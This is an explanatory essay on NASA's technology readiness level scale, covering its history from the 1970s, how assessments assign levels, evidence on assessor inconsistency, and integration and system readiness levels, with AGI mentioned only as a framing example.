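# Technology readiness levels as a measure of distance to an ambitious goal, from Apollo to AGI

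## Where the readiness scale came from

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a scale from 1 to 9 for how fully engineers have demonstrated a new technology, and under what conditions. The scale runs from level 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in actual operation. NASA developed it in the 1970s and 1980s so that researchers, mission planners and the people who set budgets could compare very different technologies, such as a rocket engine and a life-support system, in the same terms. The US Department of Defense and many other organizations later adopted it.

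The standard form of the scale comes from John Mankins, who managed technology programs at NASA. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, set out nine levels, which come to this in plain words:

| Level | What people have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Somebody has worked out a concept or an application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment confirm that the critical function works |
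| 4 | A component or breadboard works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A component or breadboard works in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system, or of a subsystem, works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the whole system works in space |
| 8 | The actual system is complete and has passed its tests for flight |
| 9 | The actual system has flown a successful mission |

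A breadboard is a rough laboratory assembly that shows a function works but lacks the final size or shape. A relevant environment reproduces the stresses of real use that most threaten the new technology. Mankins gives the example of testing a new solar-cell material in a vacuum chamber with simulated sunlight.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* illustrates the scale with fuel cells. The first suggestion to build a machine that generates electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen is at level 1, and the fuel cells that powered the space shuttle were at level 9. A proposal for a major improvement starts again at level 1, while the old design stays at level 9. Moving up the scale usually takes years. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engine nozzles quieter, went from basic concept to commercial airliners in about seven years, a rise that NASA manager Fay Collier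 called "almost meteoric".

Because a level records what people have already shown, it is natural to read it as a measure of how much is left to do. That reading is most attractive when the goal is ambitious and nobody knows when it will be reached. Landing people on the Moon was such a goal when President Kennedy proposed it in 1961, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one now. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. Some cover only economically valuable work, while others emphasize learning unfamiliar tasks as readily as a person does. Anyone who wants to measure the distance to AGI has to pick a definition first.

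### Readiness reviews in the Apollo years

Before a launch, the people responsible for a spacecraft meet to check that it is fit to fly. NASA calls this a flight readiness review, and launches were so frequent in the Apollo years that everyone at the agency was familiar with it.

In an interview for *From NASA to Startups*, an episode of the Lab to Market Leadership podcast, Mankins described how the routine spread. Alongside Apollo, NASA ran a separate program to develop technology for whatever the United States would do in space next. It was worth about a billion dollars a year in today's money, most of it at three research centers, Ames, Lewis and Langley. The researchers needed flight managers and the agency's leaders to understand how the work was progressing, so they borrowed the managers' phrase and started talking about "technology readiness reviews".

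*From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), which traces the history of the scale through policy documents, reports that NASA planners suggested a technology readiness review in 1969 for the space stations they hoped to build after Apollo. Engineers would have used it to judge whether anyone could develop the vehicle at all, whereas in a flight readiness review they check whether an existing vehicle is ready to go. Héder relies on a later retrospective by Mankins, so the two accounts are not independent. NASA never built the station, known as the Space Base, but the idea of the review survived.

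NASA did not use readiness levels to manage Apollo. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, before anyone had drawn up the first version of the scale. The habit of formal review and the word "readiness" came from Apollo. Any level now given to Apollo's technology is a judgment in hindsight.

### Ten levels, then six, then seven

NASA's budget fell steeply as the Moon program ended. Mankins remembers a cut of "80, 90%", which is too high for the agency as a whole and seems to refer to flight missions. He says space technologists responded with a series of workshops and meetings to get their field back on the agenda. These meetings produced an outlook for what the country could do in space by the year 2000. For this outlook, in about 1975, the participants rated technologies by "state of the art level", on a scale of ten levels.

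This sounds very much like Outlook for Space, a planning study that NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, started in June 1974. The study group looked at civilian space activities up to 2000, and a team led from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds NASA's planetary spacecraft, forecast the technology those activities would need. NASA published the forecast as a separate volume, *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980-2000* (1976). The team had to judge whether the technology needed for each mission would exist in time, and a common way of stating how advanced each technology was would have helped.

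Stanley Sadin worked in the space technology office at NASA headquarters and led several of the workshops. According to Mankins, Sadin combined "technology readiness" from the reviews with "level" from the ten-step scale. Ten steps were too many and too confusing, so Sadin cut them to six and later settled on seven.

More importantly, Sadin made the steps general. Until then, each discipline had described its progress through its own kinds of test, which meant little to outsiders. Sadin's descriptions were very short, "probably a little too short" in Mankins's view, but they fitted rockets, electronics and life support alike. His office could now present the whole field to the people who decided on funding, and it used the scale to persuade them from the start. It did so in a series of enormous planning documents whose message, in Mankins's paraphrase, was that all these advances were possible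 "if only you give us a little more money". Mankins was still in college in the mid-1970s, though, so he must have learned some of this from others.

NASA's *OAST Space Systems Studies Review Meeting* (1978), the working papers of a two-day meeting that Sadin's office held that January, supports part of the story. (OAST was the Office of Aeronautics and Space Technology.) John West of JPL presented "technology readiness" studies for several planned missions, including a radar orbiter for Venus and a spacecraft to bring back samples from Mars. For the Venus orbiter, West's team listed the design's components and graded each one by how developed it would be when the project started, using a seven-level scale that they described in the slides as standard. A project could commit to a component at low risk only if it was at level 5 or higher.

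That was one of seven conditions. Others concerned the component's mass and power, cost and schedule, and whether manufacturers could supply it. So even then, the engineers did not judge whether a component was safe to rely on by its level alone. Sadin called the method excellent and recommended it for all such studies. It is unclear whether JPL got its seven levels from Sadin or Sadin got his from JPL.

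Sources disagree on when Sadin conceived the scale. NASA dates it to 1974 and says it had seven levels from the start. Mankins (2007), in *Technology Readiness Assessments*, gives only the mid-1970s, as do Salazar and Russi-Vigoya (2021), of NASA's Johnson Space Center, in *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level (HRL)*. If the ten state-of-the-art levels came first, in about 1975, then 1974 looks slightly too early for the seven, so the evidence supports no date more precise than the mid-1970s.

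### The gap between research and missions

NASA created the scale partly because of money and partly because research results kept failing to reach spacecraft. Héder recounts that Explorer, Pioneer, Mariner and Apollo had left NASA with a huge stock of new technology, which the managers of missions in the 1970s wanted to adapt to their own needs. Meanwhile, other projects were testing new concepts with no particular mission in mind. Too often the handoff from these projects to a mission failed, and nobody used the concept.

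NASA managers reviewed a number of handoffs, good and bad. The research projects behind the successful ones had developed their technology further, to something close to flight readiness. The rest had stopped at a point that the researchers regarded as proof and the mission planners did not. Sadin and two colleagues at headquarters, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen, later gave this as the motive for the scale. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) quotes them blaming "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about what counted as proof of readiness. With numbered levels, the two sides could agree beforehand on how far the research had to go.

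*The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen, was the first publication of the scale outside NASA. Some writers date it to 1988 and others to 1989 because it was a conference paper in October 1988 and came out in the journal *Acta Astronautica* the next year. Héder points out that the phrase "technology readiness level" does not occur in it. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen wrote of readiness levels, which they proposed in place of four looser labels then in use: basic research, feasibility, development and demonstration.

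Their seven levels closely match the bottom seven of the modern scale. The largest differences are at levels 2, 6 and 7. Level 2 required a validated application, while the modern level 2 requires only a formulated one. Level 6 required a team to show that a system was adequate in a simulated environment, and level 7 required them to show that it was adequate in space.

The paper also laid out a new policy. Until then, large programs such as Apollo and the space shuttle had driven most of NASA's technology work, with NASA developing what they needed. The paper called this "program pull" and proposed adding "technology push", meaning work on promising technology before any mission needed it. Without a mission, a technology can't be proven in flight, so somebody has to judge it by other means, which was the purpose of the levels.

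In the 1989 scheme, the level a technology needed to reach before it could fly depended on what it was. Electronic circuits could go on a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, but propulsion systems needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. The scheme also let research programs overlap. Basic programs covered levels 1 to 4 and focused programs levels 3 to 7, so both worked on a technology at levels 3 and 4, and it was less likely to be neglected in the move from one to the other. Héder regrets that later users of the scale dropped both refinements.

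He notices that the scheme also served NASA's interests by supporting the case for building a space station. If a propulsion system should be proven in space before a mission depends on it, NASA needs somewhere in space to test it.

### Levels 8 and 9

Mankins was already trying to lengthen the seven-level version by the time it appeared in print. He had come to Sadin's office in about 1986 or 1987 and was running the technology investments for a hoped-for program of missions to the Moon and Mars. He used the levels with flight-project planners at two NASA centers, Marshall in Alabama and Johnson in Houston. He told Lab to Market Leadership that the planners began to talk of having their own "flight readiness levels", which would cover the later stages of development and leave the earlier stages to the technologists.

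Mankins saw this as "losing control of the narrative". He responded by extending the existing scale through levels 8 and 9, up to the operational system, to leave nothing for a second scale to measure. He calls this "a defensive measure". He also thinks the planners had a point, since people do need to know whether a system has worked in its real operating environment, and that separate scales for separate parts of NASA would have been a mess. The extension met a good deal of resistance until about 1989, when NASA made Mankins technology lead for the flight-project planners as well. Now holding both posts, he declared that there was one scale.

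Mankins is the only source for the story of the rival scale, and he told it decades later. The story is not especially flattering, which makes it more credible, and its dates fit other accounts. Héder also places the two new levels in the late 1980s and finds all nine in NASA's Integrated Technology Plan of 1991, which Mankins worked on. NASA's statement that it adopted nine levels in the 1990s is consistent with this.

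The scale had ended at level 7, when researchers had finished their work and could hand a proven technology to a mission. The extension to level 9 covered everyone else's remaining work, so the scale now ran from a scientific principle to a finished system in use. People could only then think of a level as a position on the way to a final goal.

Mankins wrote his white paper in 1995, during a period of repeated reorganizations and thin budgets. Nobody had asked for it, but he felt that the civilian space community still lacked a common understanding of the levels. He put it on the internet himself, at a time when, he says, "nobody even knew what the internet was". The 1989 paper had given each level a single line, and Mankins expanded each to a paragraph with an example and a rough indication of what it costs to reach. This explains another disagreement over dates. NASA says that Sadin's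 levels were formally defined in 1989, while Mankins's 2007 retrospective puts the first definitions in 1995. Olechowski and colleagues describe the 1995 versions as the first detailed ones, which fits both claims. Mankins wrote at the time that NASA's space technology planners had used the scale "on-and-off" for many years and had only recently put it into the agency's management instructions.

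## How a technology is given a level

Mankins's 1995 descriptions left engineers to decide how realistic a test had to be and how closely its results had to match the theory. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp et al., 2020) gives fuller guidance on both.

In a technology readiness assessment, reviewers examine documented evidence and assign a technology its level. They check what the technology did, how closely the tested version resembled the finished product, what the test conditions were, and whether it performed as its developers had predicted.

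### The evidence for each level

Levels 1 and 2 require only documents. A technology reaches level 1 once scientists have published peer-reviewed research on the principle behind it. It reaches level 2 once somebody has described a use for it in writing and explained why that would be feasible and worthwhile, though the use may still turn out to be impossible. In Mankins's example, once physicists had observed that some materials superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) at relatively high temperatures, engineers could propose telescope sensors that relied on this effect.

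At level 3 the developers show that the critical function, which the whole concept depends on, works. They predict a few key numbers, sometimes from rules of thumb, and then confirm them. In one of NASA's examples, engineers plan a gyroscope that senses rotation by sending laser light around a loop of optical fiber. They model the whole device but test only getting the light into the fiber and detecting it afterwards. Kimmel and colleagues' formal definition, like Mankins's, requires both analysis and experiment. A more detailed table in the guide requires only one of them, so a concept might reach level 3 on calculation alone.

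For level 4, the developers assemble the pieces into a breadboard and run it in a laboratory. The gyroscope's laser, fiber and detector now measure rotation about one axis. By this point the developers also have to work out which conditions in real use matter most and what could wear the device out.

Level 5 requires testing a brassboard in a relevant environment. A brassboard is a more realistic version with roughly the right shape and as many of the final parts as practical. (Mankins allowed a much improved breadboard at this level.) The brassboard does not have to be full size. For a proposed six-meter folding telescope that would operate at 30 kelvin, about −243 °C, engineers made one-meter mirrors from several materials, tested them at that temperature, and calculated how the full-sized mirror would perform.

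At level 6 the developers test a prototype of a system or subsystem, again in a relevant environment. The prototype has to be realistic enough to settle any serious doubt about whether the technology will work at full size. For example, if a telescope's sharpness depends on keeping two large mirrors a fixed distance apart, the developers build the mirrors and their support at full scale and expose them to the heat and vibration of a real mission. Developers can usually do level 6 tests on the ground. Mankins described an exception, a radiator that gets rid of heat by releasing droplets of liquid. Its success depends on how the droplets behave in weightlessness and vacuum together, so a prototype would have to fly in space to reach level 6.

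NASA treats level 6 as the end of technology development. It considers the remaining risk about the same as for any new design that engineers build by ordinary methods. The work after level 6 is mostly detailed design, manufacturing and testing.

Level 7 requires a prototype to be demonstrated in the operational environment, where the finished system will work. The standard example is the small rover that Mars Pathfinder carried in 1997, because NASA meant it partly as a trial for later rovers. Most technologies go straight from level 6 to level 8. Mankins thought a demonstration in space was worthwhile mainly when a mission depended on a risky technology, and that its purpose was more to give managers confidence than to answer research questions.

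To reach level 8, the developers test the flight unit, the actual item that will go on the mission. They also finish any life tests, which show whether parts will last as long as the mission needs them to. The only remaining requirement for level 9 is a successful mission.

A technology's level depends partly on how well people understand it. From level 4 to level 7, developers need a successful test, but they also have to state their predictions and the uncertainty in them beforehand, and explain any results outside that range. If the device does something unexpected, they have to find the cause and show that the behavior does no serious harm. These requirements protect against a device that works for reasons nobody understands and might stop working in untested conditions. The predictions also have to improve, from a rough estimate for one set of conditions at level 3 to detailed computer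 models at level 7 that cover nearly all the parts across the conditions of real use.

### The five steps of an assessment

Kimmel and colleagues divide an assessment into five steps. In the first, the developer and the customer agree on what the technology has to do, in what conditions and for how long. Without this agreement, the level means little, because the same equipment can be at different levels for different missions. An instrument that has worked in low Earth orbit is at level 9 for another mission to observe Earth, but may be at level 4 for a landing on Venus, where the surface is hot enough to melt lead.

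Reused equipment is often rated too high because people tend to assume that something that has flown is ready to fly again. *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of NASA's systems engineering handbook, tells assessors to drop a proven system to level 5 if its surroundings or the design around it has changed. They can raise it to 6 or 7 if the differences turn out to be small, but it is no longer at level 9.

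The requirements also become more specific as a technology advances. Early on, developers can aim at a general class of missions, such as landings on Mars, but for level 6 they need the requirements of a particular mission. An unchanged technology can therefore lose a level because the mission changed.

Next, NASA identifies what is new by sorting the parts of a design into three groups. Heritage parts have already flown in conditions at least as harsh as those of the planned mission, and the manufacturer still makes them the same way. Standard engineering covers new designs that stay within what people have already demonstrated. Everything else is new technology, and often only this group gets a level. A new technology that the mission can't do without is called a critical technology element.

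The line between standard engineering and new technology can be subtle. A metal frame that has never been tested in the cold is still standard engineering if engineers have measured how its material behaves at that temperature, because they can then calculate how the frame will perform. The same frame is new technology on Venus if nobody has measured the material in such heat.

Then the assessors choose how much of the system to test together. Testing a whole spacecraft is expensive, so they look for the smallest assembly that shows the new behavior and connects to everything else in ordinary ways. A data link that carries ten kilobits per second is ordinary, for example, but one that carries ten terabits per second would itself be a new technology. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) adds that a component tested in isolation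 can't rise above level 5. To reach level 6, the developers need either a test of the whole system or a good argument that connecting the parts will produce no surprises.

In the fourth step, assessors grade the technology using a list of questions for each level from 1 to 7. Level 1 has seven questions and level 4 has sixteen. They cover what the developer and the customer agreed, what the analysis predicted, what happened in the tests, and whether the records are complete. The developers have to answer every question successfully and support their answers with evidence such as a test report. If they fail one question, the technology stays at the level below. NASA has no such list for levels 8 and 9, because a mission's own reviews before and after launch cover the same topics.

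Finally, the assessors combine the levels of the parts into one for the system, which can be no higher than the lowest of them.

### Terrain-relative navigation, 1989 to 2021

NASA uses terrain-relative navigation to show how a technology moves through all nine levels. A spacecraft landing on Mars has only a rough estimate of its position, and it may be lost if it comes down among boulders or on a steep slope. With terrain-relative navigation, a camera photographs the ground during the descent and a computer matches the pictures to a map made from orbit. The spacecraft can then determine its position and steer to a safe spot.

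| Level | Year | Evidence | Years since previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1989 | A study for a Mars sample-return mission explored how to land at a precise spot | – |
| 2 | 2004 | Engineers set out the concept and its benefits after NASA invited proposals | 15 |
| 3 | 2005 | Researchers matched features in descent pictures to pictures from orbit | 1 |
| 4 | 2007 | Engineers ran the method on data recorded during a research rocket flight, and it performed as predicted | 2 |
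| 5 | 2013 | A working system on prototype hardware ran fast enough in the laboratory | 6 |
| 6 | 2015 | The prototype worked in real time on a helicopter over many kinds of ground | 2 |
| 7 | 2015 | The prototype helped a test rocket make two precise landings on Earth | 0 |
| 8 | 2020 | Engineers finished the flight version and all its tests | 5 |
| 9 | 2021 | The Mars 2020 rover mission used it to land | 1 |

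Terrain-relative navigation took 32 years to develop, and 15 of them passed between levels 1 and 2. It reached levels 6 and 7 in the same year. Readiness levels are an ordinal scale, which means they rank technologies but the steps between them are not equal. At the end of 2003, almost halfway through its development, terrain-relative navigation was still at level 1. Four years later it was at level 4, near the middle of the scale, but it took another 14 years to reach Mars.

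It is not clear why the first step took so long. NASA lists nothing between 1989 and 2004, and the engineers described their concept only when the agency invited proposals for a mission to test new technology. Levels 3, 4 and 5 also came after funding from particular NASA programs. So the dates may reflect when NASA was willing to fund the technology as much as how hard each step was. This is also a single case, which NASA chose after the technology had succeeded.

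Some of the grades look generous. Level 5 requires a test in a relevant environment, but the evidence for the 2013 grade comes from a laboratory, where engineers tested the system at short range and calculated how it would perform at the distances of a Mars landing. Level 7 requires a test in the operational environment, which NASA defines for spacecraft as space or the surroundings of a planet. NASA's questions for that level include whether a prototype has been "demonstrated in space". A rocket landing on Earth does not seem to meet that requirement. Under a strict reading, the technology stayed at level 6 until 2020 and skipped level 7, as most technologies do. NASA uses this case as its model example, so the grades of ordinary technologies are probably even more open to argument.

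### How far assessors agree

NASA surveyed all its centers about readiness levels in 2012 and 2013 and found a good deal of inconsistency. According to Beauchamp and Frerking's summary, technologists overestimated how ready their work was, while flight project managers were too cautious. The boards that judge mission proposals applied the levels differently from one competition to the next, and practice also varied between centers. Sometimes nobody had made clear which requirements a technology had to meet. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

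Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. NASA points out that everyone knows what a breadboard is, but not everyone defines it the same way. The term began in electrical engineering and changed meaning as other fields took it up. Even with agreed definitions, someone has to decide whether a device is close enough to the final design to be a prototype. NASA still disagrees that levels are too difficult to determine, and recommends giving the job to an experienced team with a mix of backgrounds.

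The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a problem at an earlier step. GAO's *NASA* (2019), a yearly review of the agency's largest projects, reported "some subjectivity" in how NASA identified critical technologies as well as in how it assessed them. The team behind Lucy, a spacecraft that visits distant asteroids, decided that its solar array was not critical, even though no one had used such an array in the environment where it would operate. The team behind ICON, a satellite that studied the upper atmosphere, listed a technology as critical because it would be used somewhere new. A technology that isn't listed as critical may never get a level, so leaving it off the list can make a project look more ready than it is. GAO warned that NASA could be understating its risks in this way.

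*Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, by Leete, Romero and colleagues, describes an attempt to assign levels more consistently. In 2011 NASA's Earth science managers noticed that they couldn't fairly compare the levels that different teams had given their own instruments. The people who wanted a proposed mission to fly were usually the ones who graded it. So 14 instrument teams graded their work on a common spreadsheet in 2013, and a panel of engineers from three NASA centers met each team to go over the results. The instruments were rated between levels 4 and 7.

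The panel found that one team had done too much, grading every part of its instrument, including the parts with nothing new in them, while another had left out so much that the reviewers couldn't get a clear picture. A third gave simple, standard flight software the lowest level in its system because nobody had started to write it, which confuses unfinished work with unproven technology. The reviewers made mistakes too, sometimes becoming so interested in the designs that they tried to solve the engineering problems instead of grading the technology.

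Leete and colleagues withheld the individual grades because the missions were competing with one another. Readers therefore cannot compare each team's grade with the panel's to see how much optimism the panel had to correct.

Companies report similar problems. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people with experience of readiness levels at seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They grouped the difficulties people described into 15 problems. Seven concerned the complexity of systems, and six planning and review. The other two, the subjectivity of the assessor and the imprecision of the scale, concerned whether the levels were valid.

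The level given to a technology can be subjective. An engineering manager at John Deere said that the person who favors a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". It is often hard to avoid relying on that person, who may be the only one who knows a complicated technology well enough to grade it. Olechowski and colleagues suggest several reasons for bias, including optimism, competition for money and the wish to avoid scrutiny. The definitions can also be imprecise. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which everybody had read the definition but understood it differently, so one reviewer wanted a specific test and another thought a simulation would do. Divisions of Alstom used at least three versions of the scale.

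Interviews with 19 people can show that a problem exists but not how much it matters. For *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues therefore sent a questionnaire to about 5,370 members of a professional society for systems engineers and also posted it online. Of the 190 responses, 167 were usable, and 113 people completed the part that ranked the problems. These 113 each saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in each set. Each problem appeared five times, so one person's score for it could range from −5 (always picked as least critical) to +5 (always picked as most critical).

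| Problem | Rank out of 15 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Levels don't show whether parts will work together | 1 | 1.83 |
| Levels don't cover the connections between parts | 2 | 1.47 |
| It is unclear how to grade a proven system after a change | 3 | 1.30 |
| There is no good measure for a whole system | 4 | 0.88 |
| The scale is imprecise | 5 (tied) | 0.35 |
| Assessors are subjective | 9 | 0.15 |
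| There is no good way to display the levels | 15 | −2.67 |

The top four all concern systems, and they remained the top four however Tomaschek and colleagues divided the respondents. In *Technology readiness levels*, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) combined the interviews with the survey and again concluded that system complexity was the most critical problem.

The survey does not show that subjectivity is a minor issue. Respondents picked it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times, so they were divided about it. Tomaschek and colleagues caution that the scores in the middle of the list are too close together, and opinions too varied, to say which of those problems matters more. Only a few percent of the people they contacted responded, and about 60% of the respondents worked in aerospace or defense. The researchers also asked which problems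 people found critical, and assessors who don't know they are biased would have no reason to complain about bias.

A more direct test would be to give the same evidence to several assessors separately and count how often they choose the same level, but none of these studies did that. There is good reason to believe that levels vary with the assessor and that enthusiasts grade too high, but there is no measurement of whether the assigned levels are typically off by one or by three.

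### Clearer rules and outside reviewers

The 2020 guide was NASA's main response. Beauchamp and Frerking, who helped write it, trace it to a review panel in 2010 and 2011 that asked for more consistent and accurate levels. A committee with members from every center met weekly in 2014 to work on the problem. Progress then seems to have been slow until GAO's criticism led NASA's administrator to ask for agency-wide guidance.

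Several of its rules respond to complaints. The developer and the customer have to agree on requirements at the start, so they can't argue later about what the technology was supposed to do. The flowchart for sorting parts into heritage, standard engineering and new technology gives teams less freedom over what they list as new. Writing down predictions before a test makes it harder to call a disappointing result a success.

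Kimmel and colleagues decided against using readiness levels for software. NASA had added separate definitions for software, but programmers did not use them as a standard, and Leete's panel had found that instrument developers did not generally consider them valid or useful. The guide covers systems that contain software but not the maturity of the software itself. This is slightly awkward because the guide's main example, terrain-relative navigation, depends heavily on software.

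It is also unclear whether a list of questions is the best way to grade a technology. Leete's panel used one in 2013 and found that teams had trouble following it consistently, while reviewers tended to rely on their memory of the questions. Kimmel and colleagues kept the questions, but Leete's panel replaced them with a table. Teams record in it what they built, where they tested it and how well it performed, and take the lowest grade in the row as the overall grade.

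NASA's other response is independent review, which each center organizes in its own way. At the Ames Research Center in California, the scientist in charge of an instrument grades it with a checklist and then meets a panel, which gives its own assessment to the scientist and to management. Ames started this because reviewers of its mission proposals kept criticizing its readiness levels. At JPL, an outside review board, which can only advise, stays with a project until the preliminary design review, the checkpoint by which NASA normally expects new technology to be at level 6. At the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, three senior engineers and technologists assess a technology on request.

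Goddard also has its own shortcuts. It can give a component level 7 for closely resembling one that has flown, without a demonstration of the new component in space. That may be sensible, but it differs from the standard definition, and it appears in an appendix to the guide that was meant to make ratings consistent across centers.

Independent review takes time and money, and NASA encourages it but does not require it. Leete and colleagues think that a team's own grade and a check by a small panel are enough for an instrument at an early stage, but that an expensive mission needs an independent assessment before anyone accepts that its technology is at level 6. They also recommend that the panel report directly to the official who asked for the review, because a team may ignore the panel's advice.

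Self-assessment remains common even for large missions. In 2024, 11 of NASA's major projects reported critical technologies, and nine of them assessed themselves as having reached level 6 by the preliminary design review, according to GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*. In 2019, when the maturity of critical technologies was one of the main subjects of its yearly review, GAO promised to keep watching how NASA graded technology. The stated objectives of GAO's *NASA* (2026) are cost and schedule, future risks, and the effects of staff cuts.

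## How the levels of parts become a level for the whole system

A new spacecraft or weapon usually depends on several new technologies, which are rarely all at the same level. Under NASA's weakest-link rule, the system's level can be no higher than the lowest level among them, because a mature part can't make up for an immature one. A lander with a flight-proven engine cannot land if its parachute exists only on paper. According to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a system is at level 2 if any element is at level 2, even if everything else is ready to fly.

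Under this rule, a system with one part at level 2 gets the same grade as one with ten such parts, although the second system probably needs far more work. NASA deals with this by separately rating how hard each technology will be to advance.

The lowest level among the parts is only an upper limit on the level of the whole system. If engineers have never put the parts together, the assembled unit is at a lower level than the parts. How much lower depends on how complicated the assembly is. NASA has no formula for this and leaves it to the combined judgment of senior engineers.

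### Getting a system to level 6

Because a component tested in isolation can't rise above level 5, a system needs further evidence to reach level 6. Beauchamp and Frerking let developers rely on analysis instead of a test of the whole system if they meet three conditions:

- Every new component or subsystem has reached level 5 on its own, in tests against the requirements of this particular system.
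- All the interfaces, where one part connects to another, are standard engineering.
- The system has no emergent performance, meaning behavior that appears only when the parts work together.

A pump and a pipe, for example, might each pass a vibration test but shake each other apart when connected. If engineers expect such an interaction, or if an interface is itself new technology, they have to test a larger assembly.

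With the analysis, a system can be at level 6 although nobody has tested any of its parts beyond level 5. This still seems to fit the weakest-link rule, because the analysis provides the evidence missing from the isolated tests, so the parts reach level 6 along with the system.

Analysis is much cheaper than a full test, but it covers only the possible interactions between parts that the developers have thought of in advance.

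### Why proven parts can make an unproven system

The main attempt to measure this problem comes from Brian Sauser and other researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) starts from a distinction that Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark drew in 1990 between knowing how each component works and knowing how the components fit together. Developers need both kinds of knowledge, and systems often fail because developers concentrate on the components and overlook the links.

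Their example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 partly because two technologies it had evaluated separately used different units, one English and the other metric. More work on either technology alone might never have revealed the problem, because it lay in the exchange between them.

Parts can also interfere with each other physically. *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research* (Ross, 2016) describes engineers who install a powerful new device in an existing aircraft and consider its heat only afterwards. The device and the aircraft both work, but the aircraft can't get rid of the extra heat. Ross, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, also points out that people are part of many systems. Early motorcycles, for example, had fixed foot-pegs, and manufacturers changed to folding ones only after some bad crashes.

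### Grading the links

Sauser and colleagues propose a second scale, the integration readiness level, for the link between each pair of parts. Its nine levels are, in plain words:

| Level | What engineers have shown about the link |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have chosen the medium through which the parts will connect |
| 2 | The parts can influence each other through it |
| 3 | The parts can exchange data that both can interpret |
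| 4 | The parts can check that the data received is the data sent |
| 5 | The parts can start, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | The parts can translate and label information, including its units |
| 7 | The link meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability |
| 8 | The link works in a demonstration of the whole system |
| 9 | The link has worked in a successful mission |

On this scale, the Mars Climate Orbiter's faulty link could have passed level 4, since the numbers may have arrived exactly as sent, but would have failed level 6. Members of the same group applied the scale to the orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and found that it identified the weak links in each. But they already knew what had gone wrong, and the mention of units at level 6 looks as if someone wrote it with the orbiter in mind.

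The levels also suit computers better than other machinery. Ross objects that they emphasize control and information, while many links between parts are mechanical, thermal or electrical. Ross rewrote the requirements to cover those links as well.

### The system readiness level

The group then combined both sets of grades into one number, the system readiness level. In 2002, Mankins had proposed an integrated technology index for ranking competing designs, but Sauser and colleagues thought it did not address integration well enough.

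To calculate the number for a system with n parts, divide every level by 9, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1. Call the result Tⱼ for part j and Lᵢⱼ for the link between parts i and j. A part's link to itself counts as 1, and a pair with no planned link counts as 0. The score of part i is then

Sᵢ = (Lᵢ₁T₁ + Lᵢ₂T₂ + … + LᵢₙTₙ) / mᵢ

where mᵢ is the number of links part i has, including the one to itself. The system's score is the plain average of its parts' scores:

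S = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

*The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010) gives an example of a system with three parts. Part 1 is at level 9, and parts 2 and 3 are at level 6. The link between parts 1 and 2 is at level 1, the link between parts 2 and 3 is at level 7, and parts 1 and 3 are not linked.

| Part | Sum of links × levels | Links, including itself | Score |
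|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 × 1) + (1/9 × 6/9) = 1.07 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | (1/9 × 1) + (1 × 6/9) + (7/9 × 6/9) = 1.30 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | (7/9 × 6/9) + (1 × 6/9) = 1.19 | 2 | 0.59 |

The average of the three scores is 0.52. Sauser and colleagues match ranges of this average to the phases of a US defense program: 0.40 to 0.59 is technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 is system development and demonstration, and 0.80 to 0.89 is production. So this system should still be in technology development.

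The paper's example is a system for Navy ships with 20 parts at levels 6 to 9. The system scores 0.76, which puts it in the system development and demonstration phase. The calculation also reveals parts that look more ready than they are. One part is at level 9, but both its links are only at level 5, so it scores 0.58 and falls a phase behind the rest of the system. The levels in the example are illustrative rather than measured.

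Several of the choices behind the number are arbitrary. The group first counted a missing link as 9, then changed it to 0 after finding that the 9 pushed scores up. The ranges also changed. In *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2008), the range for production began at 0.70 while the range for development still ran to 0.79, so the ship system's 0.76 fell into both.

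### Why the levels can't be averaged

A more basic problem is that readiness levels are an ordinal scale with unequal steps. The numbers show only the order of the levels, so any other rising series would work equally well.

Suppose NASA had numbered its nine levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15, and two systems each have three parts, with a fully mature link between every pair of parts in a system. The formula then reduces to the average of the parts' levels divided by 15, the highest label.

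| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the parts on the usual scale | 9, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Score with the usual labels | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The same parts with the new labels | 15, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Score with the new labels | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Y scores higher with the usual labels and X with the new ones, although nobody has built or tested anything between the two scorings. Which system looks more ready therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The weakest-link rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels, so X's weakest part is behind Y's whichever labels NASA uses.

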